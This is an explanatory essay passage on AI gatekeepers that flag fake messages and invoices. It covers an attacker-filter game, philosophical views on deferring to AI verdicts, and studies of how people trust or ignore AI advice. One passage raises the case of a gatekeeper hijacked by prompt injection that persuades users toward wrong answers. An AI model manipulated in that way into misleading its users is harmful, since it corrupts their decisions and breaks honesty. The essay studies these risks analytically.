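The attacker does best to raise the volume only until 25% of what reaches the reader is fake, because any more would make the reader start checking. So the reader never checks anything, but being ready to check limits the attack.

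Suppose there are 300 genuine items, and the software flags 60% of fakes but also 20% of genuine items. Blocking flagged items would lose too many genuine ones, so the operator passes everything on. The attacker sends 100 fakes, the reader accepts all 400 items, and the reader's payoff is 300 − 100 = 200.

Now suppose better software catches 95% of fakes and flags only 1% of genuine items. The operator starts blocking flagged items, and 297 genuine items get through. The attacker responds by sending 1,980 fakes, of which 99 get through, so fakes are again a quarter of what reaches the reader. The payoff is 297 − 99 − 3 = 195. The reader is slightly worse off because the attacker has cancelled out the filter's benefit and the filter now blocks three genuine items.

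The operator can't solve this problem by promising to pass everything on again. If the attacker believed the promise and went back to sending 100 fakes, the operator would gain by breaking it.

It would help much more to make checking easier, for example with a button that calls a supplier on the number already on file. If λ fell from .75 to .5, the reader would start checking when about 13% of arriving items were fake. With the original software, the attacker could then get only about 46 fakes accepted, and the payoff would rise from 200 to about 254.

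The second result depends heavily on attacks being free, because in the example the attacker has to send almost 20 times as many fakes to get the same share through. Ball and colleagues say their results still hold if fakes cost a little to produce, but the Storm network's pharmacy spam had thin margins and could hardly have paid for such an increase. AI-written phishing at three cents an email might be able to, if each success earned thousands of dollars. When the number of fakes is fixed and the operator takes checking costs into account, a better filter never makes the reader worse off, though improving a poor one may not help until it is accurate enough.

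The game also leaves out spam folders and warnings, treats all readers alike and assumes that players never adjust their policies within a batch. Its least realistic assumption is that readers know how accurate their filter is. Without that knowledge, they can't adjust their checking as the game requires.

### When to accept a gatekeeper's verdict

Suppose a gatekeeper marks a supplier's invoice as fake because the account number has changed. But the user called the supplier last week, using the phone number in an old contract, and was told that the company was changing banks. Should the user believe the gatekeeper?

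The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons, not just add to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines this "pre-emption" view as applied to AI. The main argument for it is that when an authority has a better track record than you do, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you less accurate. Suppose a gatekeeper is right 95% of the time, its user is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The gatekeeper will be right in 89% of their disagreements, so a user who overrules it because a message looks fine will usually be wrong.

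Lange rejects pre-emption, partly because an authority may not know everything that the person deferring to it knows. An AI's record of success may make this problem worse by leading users to assume it has already considered their reasons. Users may also be unable to recognise a corrupt source if the same source shapes most of what they see. And if an AI gives a verdict without reasons, a user who discards their own reasons has none left.

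Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, in which the user treats the verdict as strong evidence and combines it with whatever else they know. Suppose the gatekeeper puts the chance that an invoice is fake at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, but the user has heard about a change of bank. If the user is 30 times as likely to have heard this when the invoice is genuine as when it is fake, the odds of a fake fall to 0.3 to 1, or about 23%. That is still high enough to justify a second call before paying $20,000.

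This calculation works only if the gatekeeper had no information about the first call. If it had already read the user's notes, the user would be counting the same evidence twice. It also matters who called whom, since a forger could have phoned the user to announce the new account.

A defender of pre-emption could reply that a gatekeeper without information about the call is not an authority on this invoice. That seems right, so the two views can agree here. They differ more when the user has only a general impression of a message that the gatekeeper has also read.

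In practice, Lange's rule is to defer to a proven AI authority unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question is outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making errors.
- A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to pre-emption with exceptions than to weighing all the evidence every time, so it is more practical for someone with a full inbox. But the first two conditions require information about the AI's performance that few users have. Lange thinks few current systems have earned this kind of deference.

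Deferring to an AI gatekeeper could leave users with less control over what they come to believe, even if the gatekeeper made no errors. Coeckelbergh (2025) argues in *AI and Epistemic Agency* that AI can make it harder for people to revise their beliefs, even when nobody intends to manipulate them.

### Whether people notice a wrong verdict

Lange's rule requires people to recognise when an AI is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. In the third, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received an AI's advice on five of them. On the first four, the AI was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that students had given with an average confidence of 95%.

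Some students had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a one-line verdict. Some learned the correct answer after each question and others did not. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| Form of advice | Correct answers shown? | AI previously always right | AI previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
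| One-line verdict | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line verdict | No | 19% | 16% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the bad adviser, though about a fifth of those who talked to it still abandoned a correct answer. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no reliable difference. Users of an authenticity filter usually don't get that feedback either.

The AI in this experiment had instructions to persuade. An honest gatekeeper would not have such instructions, but one hijacked by prompt injection might. In the first experiment, students who realised that the AI was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them.

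The results also suggest that a gatekeeper that argues its case is riskier than one that attaches a short label. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) goes further and recommends that AI systems stop giving users reasons for their answers. It argues that step-by-step "reasoning" can make a model look like a thinking expert and so encourage users to defer to it. This argument is conceptual, not experimental, and it conflicts with Marchal and colleagues' demand that agents show their evidence. A gatekeeper could partly meet both concerns by showing facts the user can check, such as the old and new account numbers, without a long explanation.

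### When people should have listened

Other experiments found that people trust AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on subjects including deepfakes, news headlines and medical images. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly disagreed with their first judgment, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed.

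Whether this stubbornness helps depends on how often the AI is right. In 1,000 average cases, the AI disagreed with the person in about 340, correctly in about 210 and wrongly in about 130. People who received its advice ended up right in roughly 175 of these 340 cases, but would have been right in about 210 if they had always followed the AI.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found similar resistance in lie detection. They showed 373 people ten written statements each, half of them deceptive, with verdicts from a simulated AI that was either 54% or 89% accurate. People followed the more accurate AI more closely. But the more confident a verdict was, the more they departed from it, especially when it called a statement a lie. Their changes either made the AI's judgments worse or did not improve them.

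Loconte et al. suggest that people overestimate their ability to spot lies and are reluctant to accuse others. A forger would choose to impersonate a colleague, and the same reluctance could lead the user to dismiss a correct warning about the message.

These findings conflict less with those of Jones and colleagues than they first appear to. Most students resisted a one-line verdict that contradicted a confident belief, but many gave way in conversation. The tasks and participants differed too much to establish that the form of advice explains the difference. Still, the same person might ignore a gatekeeper's label when it is correct and believe its explanation when it is wrong.

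### Whether people's own skill declines

A user who relies on an accurate gatekeeper may still need to judge a message without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four news items, each an image with a headline, discussed them with an AI and judged them again. Then they judged new items alone.

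The AI raised participants' accuracy on the items they discussed with it by about 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline was on fake news items.

The decline is a reason for concern but weak evidence of lasting harm. The study had no control group doing the same task without AI, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of it. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, had fallen by only 6.8 points by week 4, which could easily be due to chance. Rani and colleagues interpret this small drop as a sign that people partly recovered between sessions.

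The researchers had also removed in advance the six items that the AI misjudged, so participants had no wrong verdicts to learn from. Over the month, about a quarter of them grew more confident that the AI was teaching them to spot fakes, although the group's unaided accuracy did not improve. People whose AI asked them guiding questions tended to do better alone, but this is only a correlation. It suggests that a gatekeeper could occasionally ask its user what looks wrong with a message before giving the answer.

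### Several judges instead of one

Berger and colleagues found a way to use AI that doesn't require people to know when to trust it. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

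Given the averages above, the second person's vote would be right in about 210 of the 340 disagreements. Adding this vote is no more accurate than always following the AI, but it keeps people involved and their judgments independent. However, it requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which is reasonable for a large payment but not for a whole inbox.

The philosophy paper *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues more broadly that many human intermediaries, such as newspapers, podcasts and civic groups, should judge public information and challenge one another. AI would be only one more source among them.

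The argument begins with a circular problem. To know that the claims an AI blocks are misinformation, its developers need to know that its selection process is reliable, but to know that, they need to know that the claims it selects are misinformation. Expert consensus helps only to a limited extent, because experts sometimes change their minds or agree for practical reasons, and they disagree most on the hardest questions. A central AI that blocks a claim also prevents rivals from showing that the claim was right, or from learning why people believe it and giving them a better answer.

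The best reply is what the paper calls the symmetry problem: a dishonest intermediary can copy whatever an honest one does to win trust. An AI that used expert consensus to exclude the worst sources might therefore do better than an open contest that liars can win. The paper answers that usually no neutral test can tell good sources from bad, and that pretending to have one is worse because people then can't challenge the AI's errors.

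That is a good reason to keep decisions open to challenge, but it doesn't show that challenges will usually correct the wrong ones. Even by the paper's own account, open debate can persuade a majority to give up true beliefs for false ones. Debate also takes up the reader's time, and someone who decides that one check is not worth making, like the reader in Ball and colleagues' game, is unlikely to compare five newspapers.

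The circle is also easier to escape when the question is who sent a message. Whether a headline about vaccines is misleading can depend on judgment, but whether a supplier sent an invoice is a matter of fact that a call to the supplier can settle. The call also solves the symmetry problem, because a forger who can copy the supplier's logo and tone usually can't answer calls to the supplier's number.

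A user may have nobody to call to verify public news or video, but could consult several gatekeepers, much as Bluesky users choose among labelling services. If the gatekeepers ran on different models, their disagreements would show which items are most worth the user's time.
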